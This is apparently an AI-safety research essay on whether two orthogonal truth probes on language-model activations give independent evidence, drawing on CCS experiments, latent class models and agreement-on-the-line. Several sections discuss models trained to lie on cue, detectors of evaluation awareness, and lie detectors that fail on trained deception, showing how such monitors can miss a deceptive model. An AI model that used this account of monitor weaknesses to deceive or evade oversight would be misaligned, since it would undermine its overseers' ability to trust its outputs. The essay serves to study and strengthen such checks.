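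If the starting vectors are exactly orthogonal and have length 1, the cosine between any two probes is λ²/(1 + λ²), which is 0.95 when λ² is 19. One of these probes could read truth and the other popular belief, in which case only the second would fail on misconceptions. In the same construction, a feature's two vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, have a cosine of 0.05. A probe can therefore read a feature perfectly while pointing almost at right angles to the vector that represents it.

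This arrangement needs long vectors, with a length of about 4.5 in the example with a cosine of 0.95. Garg and colleagues prove in Proposition 11 that limiting the length restricts the effect. If every vector has a length of at most 1.1 and the probes read their features almost exactly, two probes for different features can have a cosine of at most about 0.56. With a maximum length of 1, the two probes must be nearly orthogonal. A penalty on large weights would also discourage a component like b*, which adds length without improving the predictions. Trained probes are therefore unlikely to be as misleading as Proposition 9 allows, although an unpenalised probe might come closer.

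Proposition 11 applies to probes for different features. It doesn't limit how many orthogonal probes can read the same feature, which is the more worrying possibility for someone who wants an independent check.

### Twenty orthogonal probes from one method

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on orthogonal truth probes. Roger ran contrast-consistent search (CCS) 20 times, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The idea came from Nora Belrose.

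The two models were UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model specially trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. Roger kept only datasets on which a supervised linear probe was at least 90% accurate. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of probes trained on all the datasets together fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second, and only slightly over all 20 rounds. Roger said the resulting probes used "completely different information", and concluded that it might be hard to find which direction corresponds to the model's beliefs.

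Two of Roger's other results complicate this interpretation. Random, untrained directions were about 75% accurate on some easy datasets once he had chosen the better of the two possible labellings, so probes can evidently do fairly well on such data without finding a special direction. When he removed a single direction from the activations, the difference between the averages for true and false statements, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. He took this to mean that the data were not intrinsically redundant, because one direction held all the information a linear probe could use.

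#### The exchange with Burns and Mennen

In the comments under Roger's post, Burns, the original CCS paper's lead author, agreed that CCS does not find a uniquely good direction, but asked how many of the 20 directions were functionally different. If they all sorted statements into true and false in roughly the same way, he would count them as equivalent. His best guess was that true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, and that many different boundaries fit between them in a space with so many dimensions. The result of removing the difference of means suggested to him that there was only one truth-like feature.

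Mennen objected to Roger's claim about redundancy with an example much like the one at the start of this section. Suppose each coordinate of the activations is X + εᵢ, where X is a signal that varies a lot and εᵢ is a small amount of noise specific to that coordinate. Each coordinate is then an almost perfect probe for X, and the coordinate directions are orthogonal. Removing one coordinate makes little difference because the others still carry X, but subtracting the average of the coordinates from each of them removes X completely.

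In the example, as in Roger's results, accuracy stays high when probes are removed one after another but drops when the average is removed. Roger accepted that he had used a narrow definition of redundancy, but maintained that his result showed a single direction could contain all the information.

A later comment in the thread explains this algebraically. Roger's procedure removed only a probe's direction v, which leaves directions w with w · v = 0, and their scores can still correlate with the scores of v. Removing Σv instead, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, leaves only directions with wᵀΣv = 0. Since wᵀΣv is the covariance of the two scores, the remaining probes' scores are uncorrelated with those of v.

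Mennen added that something like his example must be happening whenever several orthogonal probes all recover a feature well. He is right in that their scores must be related. Suppose two probes are each 91% accurate on equal numbers of true and false statements, and their scores are normally distributed within each class. The correlation between their scores over all the statements must be at least 0.29, whatever the angle between the probes. It would be 0.64 if their errors were independent and 1 if their scores were identical. High accuracy therefore guarantees that the probes share some signal, but it doesn't determine how much their errors overlap.

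#### Whether averaging would remove the errors

Another commenter suggested averaging the 20 probes, expecting a substantial improvement because orthogonal probes would use roughly uncorrelated information. Someone replied that an average of linear probes is also a linear probe, so if it were better, supervised training would already have produced it. Someone else answered that averaging often helps on new data because it cancels uncorrelated errors.

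The argument about training is correct for the training data, where the optimiser selects the best linear probe it can find. Averaging could still improve results on new statements by reducing the noise that each probe has picked up. But this case for averaging relies on the probes' errors being uncorrelated, which orthogonality doesn't guarantee.

Mennen's example shows when averaging would work. The next table compares three invented versions of it, each with 20 coordinates and one probe per coordinate. The shared signal X is 1 or −1, and there is enough noise to make each probe wrong on 10% of statements.

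| | X is always right | X is wrong on 5% | X is wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each probe wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cosine between any two probes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score correlation | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Two probes both wrong | 1.0% | 4.8% | 10% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 probes wrong | almost 0% | 5% | 10% |

When X is the truth itself, noise causes all the errors, and averaging removes nearly all of them. When X is popular belief, averaging measures popular belief very precisely but corrects none of its misconceptions. In all three columns, the probes are orthogonal and equally accurate, and removing the average coordinate would reduce every linear probe to chance accuracy. Roger's results are therefore compatible with any of the three.

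Roger's experiment shows that the CCS objective leaves many directions to choose from, but Mennen's example undermines the further claim that these directions use completely different information. Burns may well be right that they are functionally equivalent, but this is a guess until someone compares their answers. If they are equivalent, 20 probes would offer no more protection than one, so one probe could not be used to check another.

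### Orthogonal directions that work across domains

As described earlier, Ying and colleagues used supervised probes to find a series of orthogonal, domain-general directions. As in Roger's experiment, each new direction is orthogonal to the previous ones only in the ordinary sense, so the probes' scores can still be correlated.

In a second stage, Ying and colleagues removed these general directions, along with others that several domains shared, and trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions were still accurate on their own domain but close to guessing on the others, so these probes behave differently. For example, a direction specific to definitions and one specific to sycophantic lies would make different mistakes on definitions if the first is usually right there and the second is guessing. The evidence for this difference is the probes' accuracies rather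 than their orthogonality, since the general directions were just as orthogonal but showed no sign of behaving differently.

Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones. If so, two general directions could be different mixtures of the same domain-specific directions, and could produce the same errors because of the components they share.

Neither study reports how often two of its orthogonal probes were wrong on the same statement. Roger reports accuracies, losses and some cosines, and Ying and colleagues report accuracies for each domain. These figures barely limit how much the probes' errors could overlap.

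A researcher could repeat Roger's experiment with labelled misconceptions and count the joint errors for each pair of probes. This would show whether the 20 directions resemble the left-hand or the right-hand column of the table above.

### Papers that treat a small cosine as independence

Probes with different directions may still give the same answers, so a small cosine does not show that two probes read separate things, although people often infer this. Bajwa and Poesio, who compared five probes for each of three behaviours, describe cosines well below 1 as a sign of "genuinely different directions", which is true of the directions themselves.

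*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares two probes on the same layer, one that predicts whether the model will judge a particular answer to be correct and one that predicts how reliably the model can retrieve the information. Their directions had a cosine of 0.007, and the paper concludes that the error-detection signal is not a proxy for question difficulty. That may be true, but the cosine can't confirm it, because two random directions would usually have a cosine close to zero, and so could two probes that both respond to difficulty. Correlating the probes' scores over the same questions would be a more direct test.

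*One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) relies on the same inference in its training method. It trains several truthfulness probes with a loss term that pushes their directions towards orthogonality, so that each will capture "independent complementary features". But orthogonal probes can make identical errors, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do in the opening example. Penalising correlation between the probes' scores, separately for true and false statements, would be closer to the stated aim.

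*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed example, although it studies a model's representation of its own situation rather than truth. Li and colleagues trained probes for six states, such as whether the model is being evaluated, how risky a mistake would be and how expert the audience is. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that framed the same question differently. Across five models, the largest cosine between two probes was 0.25 in absolute value, and the average was below 0.06 in every model. They concluded that the six states are structurally independent.

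Li and colleagues also found evidence of a large shared component. For each state, they calculated the difference between the average activations under the two framings, and a single direction accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in these differences. They interpret this direction as a general signal that the prompt has been modified, and argue that the trained probes pick out separate directions within this shared structure. But orthogonal probes can all respond to one shared signal, as Mennen's example shows, so the small cosines don't rule out that several of these probes respond partly to the modification itself.

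Another problem with the comparison is that Li and colleagues used the probe from the best layer for each state, and the best layers differ. In the 14-billion-parameter model, most states were easiest to read in layers 4 to 6, but audience expertise was easiest in layer 18. As explained earlier, a cosine between directions from different layers has no clear meaning.

Li and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the angles alone. They added all six directions to a model's activations at once and measured whether its behaviour changed as predicted for each state. In the 30-billion-parameter model, five of the six measures moved as predicted. However, the test used only 16 questions. If each measure were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, five or more would move as predicted about 11% of the time. A shared factor could also move several measures together.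 A more informative test would add one direction at a time and check whether the other five measures stay the same.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) starts from a similar pattern, in probes for lying and sycophancy, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The full probe directions had a cosine of about 0.1. The paper attributes this to overfitting, with each probe learning features specific to its own task in addition to a component shared by both. The difference-of-means directions captured only the shared component, and within the smaller subspace that the tasks share, probes transferred between tasks with an AUROC of 0.83 in a Gemma model. This interpretation is better supported than one based on the angle alone because the paper also tested what the probes can predict.

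### Uncorrelated scores on a family of misconceptions

The within-class correlation avoids the problems with angles, but two probes with a within-class correlation of zero can still fail together on a whole family of misconceptions.

Suppose each probe's threshold is two standard deviations above the average score of ordinary false statements, so it wrongly accepts 2.3% of them. Both probes score one family of popular falsehoods four standard deviations higher than ordinary false statements. The family's average score is then two standard deviations above the threshold, so each probe accepts 97.7% of these falsehoods.

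The shared shift raises both probes' error rates in this family, but their scores within it can still be uncorrelated, because adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation. Their errors can be independent too. Each probe accepts 97.7% of the falsehoods, so if the errors are independent, both probes accept the same falsehood 95.5% of the time (0.977²). When the probes agree about a statement in this family, they are therefore almost always wrong.

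Pooling the family with ordinary false statements would normally make the correlation positive, but the effect may be too small to notice, or something else may cancel it. The table gives an example of each.

| False statements in the test | Within-class correlation | Each probe wrong | Both wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary, with uncorrelated scores | 0 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 1% from the family, the rest uncorrelated | 0.14 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.29 |
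| 2% from the family, the rest correlated at −0.32 | 0 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 0.43 |

In the middle row, the family makes joint errors about ten times as common as independence predicts, but the correlation is only 0.14. A test with 200 false statements could barely distinguish that correlation from zero, and it would have a 13% chance of including no members of the family.

In the bottom row, the probes' scores tend to move in opposite directions on ordinary statements and to rise together on the misconceptions. These two effects cancel exactly, so the within-class correlation is zero, but joint errors are about eleven times as common as they would be under independence. Zero correlation would guarantee independent errors if the scores within a class were jointly normal, but a class that mixes ordinary statements with a shifted family is not.

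Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation could easily hide a small family of statements that both probes get wrong. This is the uneven difficulty described earlier, with both difficulty functions close to 1 on the same few statements. Counting the errors for each family separately would reveal it quickly, because both probes would accept about 19 out of 20 falsehoods from this family.

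## Deciding how far to trust agreement on statements without labels

Researchers can label a misconception only after somebody has corrected it. A test built from labelled misconceptions measures how often two truth probes share mistakes that people now recognise, but the probes may be most needed on statements that nobody can yet label.

A probe could even get a perfect score on such a test without tracking truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a distinction that Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what a model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Suppose two probes have both learned to track the opinion of well-informed people. Every label in a set of corrected misconceptions matches that opinion, so the probes would make no joint errors on the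 test, but both would be wrong about any statement that well-informed people are mistaken about.

### What the answers alone can reveal

The probes' answers to unlabelled statements are easy to collect and might be enough to estimate how often the probes are wrong. With k probes there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers. The counts of these patterns must add up to the number of statements, so only 2ᵏ − 1 of them can vary freely. If the probes' errors are independent of each other among true statements and among false ones, there are 2k + 1 unknowns, which are the share of statements that are true and each probe's error rates on true and on false statements.

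| Probes | Free counts | Unknowns if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

With three probes, a researcher can solve for all seven unknowns, but no count is left over to test whether the errors are independent. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the solution for three medical tests and warns that the estimates have no basis if the errors are not independent.

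Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because many diseases have no definitive test, or "gold standard". Walter and Irwig review latent class models, which treat each patient's true condition as unknown and estimate error rates from the pattern of test results. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if both are given to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three free counts, which makes six in total, enough to estimate the six unknowns, which are the two rates of disease and two error rates for each test. The method assumes that a test's error rates are the same in both populations and that the tests' errors are independent. Vacek showed in 1985 that the method underestimates the error rates if the tests tend to fail together.

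Later models allow for dependence between errors, but they have more unknowns. Dendukuri and Joseph's Bayesian approach of 2001 uses prior assumptions to estimate what the counts alone cannot determine. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) that Bayesian fitting is now common for these models. For truth probes, choosing a prior on how often they err together would largely mean assuming what we want to measure.

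#### Why a fourth probe does not settle the matter

Four probes give six more counts than are needed to fit the model, so the data can contradict its assumption of independence. But even a perfect fit doesn't show that the probes track truth. The table gives two made-up explanations of the same answers, both with half of the statements true. In the right-hand column, the popular view is wrong on 10% of true statements and 10% of false ones.

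| | Probes track truth | Probes track popular belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probe departs from what it tracks | 5% | 5% |
| Two probes agree | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Three probes agree | 86% | 86% |
| Each probe wrong | 5% | 14% |
| Error correlation (phi) | 0 | 0.61 |
| Unanimous answer of three wrong | 0.01% | 10% |

A latent class model would fit these answers perfectly and estimate that each probe is wrong 5% of the time. Its estimate of the truth is whatever the probes have in common. Adding any number of probes would not help if they also tracked popular belief, because each pattern of answers would be just as probable if the probes tracked popular belief as if they tracked the truth.

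Even when the answers reveal dependence, they may not show how harmful it is. In another invented example, four probes are each wrong on 2% of ordinary statements, which make up 90% of the set. On the other 10%, every probe has an error rate of 30% in one version of the example and 70% in the other. Errors are independent within each group, and half of the statements in each group are true. In both versions, the probes split two against two on 2.9% of all statements, about three times as often as their pairwise agreement rates would predict if all errors were independent.

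This excess of ties shows that some statements are harder than others, but not whether the error rate on the harder ones is 30% or 70%. Being wrong 70% of the time gives the same answers as being wrong 30% of the time with every label reversed, so each of the 16 patterns has the same probability in both cases. But a unanimous answer is wrong 0.09% of the time if the error rate is 30%, and 2.8% of the time if it is 70%.

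The example is a finite mixture model because it divides statements into hidden groups. *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, by Erosheva and Joutard, names this as one of two common ways to model dependence. The other, Gaussian random effects, gives each statement a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution, which raises or lowers every probe's error rate together. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that choosing the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimated error rates, and that with few tests the quality of the fit may not show which kind is right.

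#### Labelling a small random sample

A few labels can help much more than extra probes. In a follow-up study, Albert and Dodd found that definitive results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, from the US National Institutes of Health, summarises the study.

In the example with popular belief, a researcher could draw 50 statements at random from those on which all three probes agree and pay experts to determine whether they are true. If the probes track popular belief, about five of the agreed answers will be wrong, and the chance of finding none is 0.5%. The sample has to be random because experts who choose the statements that are easiest to settle will tend to choose those where popular belief is correct.

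This is the best option when labels are expensive or slow to get, for example when checking a statement requires a laboratory test or waiting to see whether a prediction comes true. It doesn't help with statements that no available expert or experiment can settle.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Agreement can predict accuracy well in some settings. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of image classifiers on familiar data and on shifted data, such as new or artificially corrupted photographs. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the familiar data, using a transformation that stretches values near 0% and 100%, and the points often lay on a straight line. The agreement rates of pairs of classifiers, plotted the same way, lay on a line with almost the same slope and intercept.

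Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a researcher can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert a known accuracy on familiar data into a predicted accuracy on new data. The more accurate version of the method requires at least three classifiers. On eight datasets where the pattern held, its predictions were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On two where it did not hold (tissue samples from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras), they were off by about 5 points. A researcher can detect such cases without labels because the agreement rates do not form a line either.

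Applying this to truth probes is harder. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes for agreement and accuracy matched only for neural networks, not for linear classifiers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reported a match for linear classifiers trained on a frozen image model, but only when they started from different random weights. Classifiers that differed only in the order or selection of their training data agreed too often on the shifted data. On corrupted images, the average percentage error of the predictions was 15% with random starting weights, 37% with reordered data and 36% with different subsets.

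Random starting weights may not make truth probes different enough. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so a probe trained until it converges reaches the same final weights wherever it starts. The image classifiers stayed different because their training stopped before they converged.

According to a 2025 theory by Baek and colleagues, the method needs pairs of linear classifiers with low and consistent similarity, measured by a version of the Mahalanobis cosine, and this requirement gets stricter as the shift grows. The method tends to fail when a few directions hold most of the variance, as they do in language models' activations. In a test on 19 kinds of image corruption, the linear trend was noticeably weaker for agreement than for accuracy on six of them.

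Their theory also assumes that the shift may shrink or tilt the difference between the average activations of the two classes but never reverses it. Misconceptions can break this assumption. Suppose two probes track popular belief with 5% noise. On ordinary facts, where the popular view is right, they are 95% accurate and agree 90.5% of the time. On misconceptions they still agree 90.5% of the time, so the method predicts no loss of accuracy, but their accuracy falls to 5%.

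A fall in agreement on the target statements is a useful warning that at least one probe has become less accurate. Steady agreement is only weak evidence that the probes are still accurate, because probes that share a confounding feature can keep agreeing even when they are wrong.

### Predicting misconceptions that the test left out

If researchers cannot tell from unlabelled answers how often probes err together, they have to estimate it from labelled misconceptions and test how well the estimate transfers. One way is to leave out a whole group of related families, such as all the misconceptions about law, predict its joint error rate from the other groups, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. They then repeat this for every group.

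In the made-up example below, each group contains 100 unrelated misconceptions.

| Group left out | Predicted joint error rate | Actual joint error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 8.2% | 4% |
| Law | 8.0% | 5% |
| History | 7.8% | 6% |
| Physics | 7.6% | 7% |
| Language | 7.4% | 8% |
| Statistics | 6.0% | 15% |

The average joint error rate is 7.5%, but someone who had never tested the probes on statistics would have expected a rate of 6% there and found 15%. If the rates are roughly normally distributed across groups, the 95% upper limit is 10.7% for the average over many such groups and 16.1% for a single new group. The higher limit applies to someone who plans to use the probes on one unfamiliar subject.

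Both limits depend on the new group coming from the same source as the old ones, which is not true of a set of uncorrected misconceptions. Leaving out groups by topic alone therefore makes the test too easy. A better test leaves out groups that differ from the rest in the same way the target statements will.

Claims that experts corrected only after the model's training text ends would be especially useful. The training text contains the old expert opinion but not the correction, so two probes that track expert opinion would both get these claims wrong. There may be few such claims, and a model might have inferred the right answer to some of them from other evidence, but they resemble uncorrected misconceptions more closely than famous myths do.

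A researcher can also imitate the gap between people who supply labels and people who know the answers, using a method called sandwiching. The researcher builds a system using only non-experts' labels, then evaluates it against experts' answers. For truth probes, this would mean training both probes on labels from people who hold some of the misconceptions, then using the correct labels to count the statements that both probes get wrong.

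### Models trained to err on cue

Another check is to train a model to give wrong answers in response to a cue. The researcher knows the right answers and can see whether two probes recover them or repeat the model's mistakes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced a large early set of such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models trained to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did.

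Bob's errors were systematic. In the addition task, he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, and in a sentiment task he judged a review by whether it contained positive words. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In the real problem, too, people can label only easy statements, and the model may not answer the others truthfully.

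Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best of seven methods, with an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's context scored 0.87, so logistic regression recovered 75% of the gap between them. Recovery ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on both the sentiment task and a geography task, excluding two datasets that gave unreliable figures.

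<br>

Probes in later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's answers, so two late-layer probes could share most of his errors. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) rarely reproduced his answers, but it recovered only 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy statements. CCS needs almost no labels, so it can also be trained on the target statements, but training it on all the statements lowered the recovery to 15%.

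Mallen and colleagues observe that a method no more accurate than existing sources can still be useful if its errors are decorrelated from theirs. They report AUROCs rather than how often two probes failed on the same statement, but anyone who repeats the experiment can count these shared failures. The count should include only statements where Alice and Bob give different answers, since the others do not test the planted error.

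Later results are less encouraging. Cooney, whose 13 models with hidden beliefs appeared earlier, gives the median balanced accuracy of each detector before and after the change from prompted to trained lying:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
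| Classifier using output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney used a prompt instead of training to create a similar hidden belief about the user's gender, the "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably weakened it. The other two were near chance even with the prompt. Thresholds also contributed, because the "Did you lie?" probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. Better thresholds might remove some of the joint errors in such a test, so recording the scores as well as the answers is worthwhile.

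Training detectors on more lies does not reliably solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the detectors barely outperformed models that were only prompted to detect lying.

#### What planted errors may fail to represent

A model trained to give wrong answers on cue usually still has the right answer in its activations, whereas a model that has learned a misconception may not. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, adds that trained lies often concern facts that can be checked without understanding the model's goals. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) compared a model that knew the truth and lied on cue with one trained only to give the same wrong answers. Their outputs were identical, but the lying model's activations had more than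 twice the rank (roughly, the number of independent directions they use). Two probes might both detect this sign of conflict between what the model knows and what it says, and so do well on trained lies but fail together on errors the model makes sincerely.

Conversely, a model trained to state a falsehood may come to believe it, or may learn to give the reply automatically. Cooney surveyed seven families of published models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, trained to believe secretly that the user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations. If a model lacks the intended belief, a probe that reads it correctly may be marked wrong.

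Checking what a model believes is circular, because showing that its belief differs from what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and *Telling FIBS*, which retests seven of the model types, both used only lies that were visible in the model's written reasoning, so neither study shows how probes perform on lies that leave no trace there.

How researchers plant an error may also matter. Cooney's models learned from edited transcripts of a model following a prompt, and they may still resemble prompted models. Jayabahu saw an apparent difference between deception learned through rewards and deception that followed an instruction, but the difference did not recur in matched comparisons from other model families. It is therefore unclear how far results from one method of planting errors apply to another.

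Fine-tuning changes the activations, so Cooney trained new detectors for every model. A researcher who does the same with truth probes learns about the two procedures for training the probes rather than the two probes already in use on the original model.

Tests with planted errors are therefore more useful for ruling out a pair of probes than for approving one. If two probes repeatedly follow the same planted error, that is a strong reason to distrust their agreement in similar contexts. If they don't, they may still share errors on false statements that the model represents as true.

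### A decision procedure

The procedure combines the labelled results with an explicit assumption about the target statements:

1. Choose the largest share of wrong answers that the intended use can tolerate among the answers on which the probes agree.
2. Estimate the joint error rate for each group of misconceptions and for ordinary facts, with upper confidence limits.
3. Calculate the overall joint error rate for a range of assumptions about how many target statements resemble misconceptions.
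4. Divide each result by the matching agreement rate to get the share of agreed answers that are wrong.
5. Compare this with the error rate of the best single probe.

As an invented example, suppose that probes A and B have a joint error rate of 7.5% on the six groups of misconceptions above, where A is wrong on 15% of statements and B on 12.5%. On 2,000 ordinary facts, A is wrong on 3%, B on 2% and both on 0.5%. If 5% of the target statements resemble the misconceptions, the overall joint error rate is

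0.05 × 7.5% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.85%

If half of them do, it is 4%. The upper limit is 10.7% for misconceptions, based on the variation between groups, and 0.85% for ordinary facts.

| Share resembling misconceptions | Both wrong | Agreed answer wrong | Agreed answer wrong, at upper limits | B alone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.85% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
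| 100% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 12.5% |

The share of misconception-like statements affects the result more than any other number in the calculation, and nobody can measure it without labels. The user can instead work backwards from the error rate they can tolerate. If they can accept 2% of agreed answers being wrong, agreement is good enough at the upper limits as long as no more than about 11% of the target statements resemble misconceptions. They can then consider whether a share that low is plausible for the subject.

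The agreement rate on the target statements is a partial check on what share of them are misconceptions. These probes would agree on 96% of ordinary facts but only 87.5% of misconceptions, so a rate of 90% would suggest that the share is well above 11%. A rate of 96% would not show that the share is low, because the probes might agree more often on the misconceptions among the target statements than they did on those in the test.

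The probes disagree on about 8% of statements if half resemble misconceptions, and those statements get no agreed answer. To compare agreement fairly with B alone, the researcher can also leave out the 8% of statements that B scores closest to its threshold. If that lowered B's error rate to 4.4%, the same as for the agreed answers, probe A would be adding nothing. The researcher can test this on the labelled sets, weighted to match the assumed share of statements that resemble misconceptions.

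#### Accepting, discounting or disregarding agreement

Accepting agreement is reasonable if three conditions hold. First, the share of agreed answers that are wrong, calculated at the upper limits, stays within the tolerance for every plausible share of misconception-like statements. Second, agreement outperforms the best single probe when both decline to answer equally often. Third, the results on the held-out groups were not far from what was expected. With a tolerance of 2%, the example meets the first condition for routine factual statements of which perhaps 5% resemble misconceptions.

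Users should trust agreement less when its benefit depends on an optimistic assumption. If up to half of the target statements might resemble misconceptions, the user should assume an agreed answer has about a 6% chance of being wrong, not 1%. That error rate may be low enough to use agreement for deciding which statements people should check first, but not for replacing their checks.

Agreement between the probes adds no reason to believe an answer if agreed answers are no more accurate than those of the best single probe, which is almost the case in the bottom row at the upper limits. The same applies to any group where more than half of the agreed answers are wrong, and to any context in which both probes followed a planted error. An agreed answer may still be right in these cases.

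Agreement is hardest to judge when experts on the subject may be wrong and there are no recently corrected claims to test on. The labelled misconceptions then give no sound upper limit. Agreement between probes should count for no more than a single probe's answer, which is itself of unknown reliability.

#### What the record should contain

In addition to the counts and individual answers described earlier, the record of the test should make it possible to reconstruct the decision. It should include:

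- the exact model, layers, prompts and thresholds, and the data used to choose them
- the tolerance, and evidence that the researcher set it before seeing the results
- how the target statements were selected, and the probes' agreement rate on them
- the assumed range for the share of misconception-like statements, with the reasons for it
- the predicted and actual joint error rate for every group left out
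- the results for models trained to err on cue, including how the researcher planted the errors and checked the models' beliefs
- the decision for each type of statement, and the changes that would require a new test, such as further training of the model

The record should also list the kinds of statement the test did not cover, so that anyone who later finds the probes agreeing about one of these knows that the test gives no reason to trust their answer.
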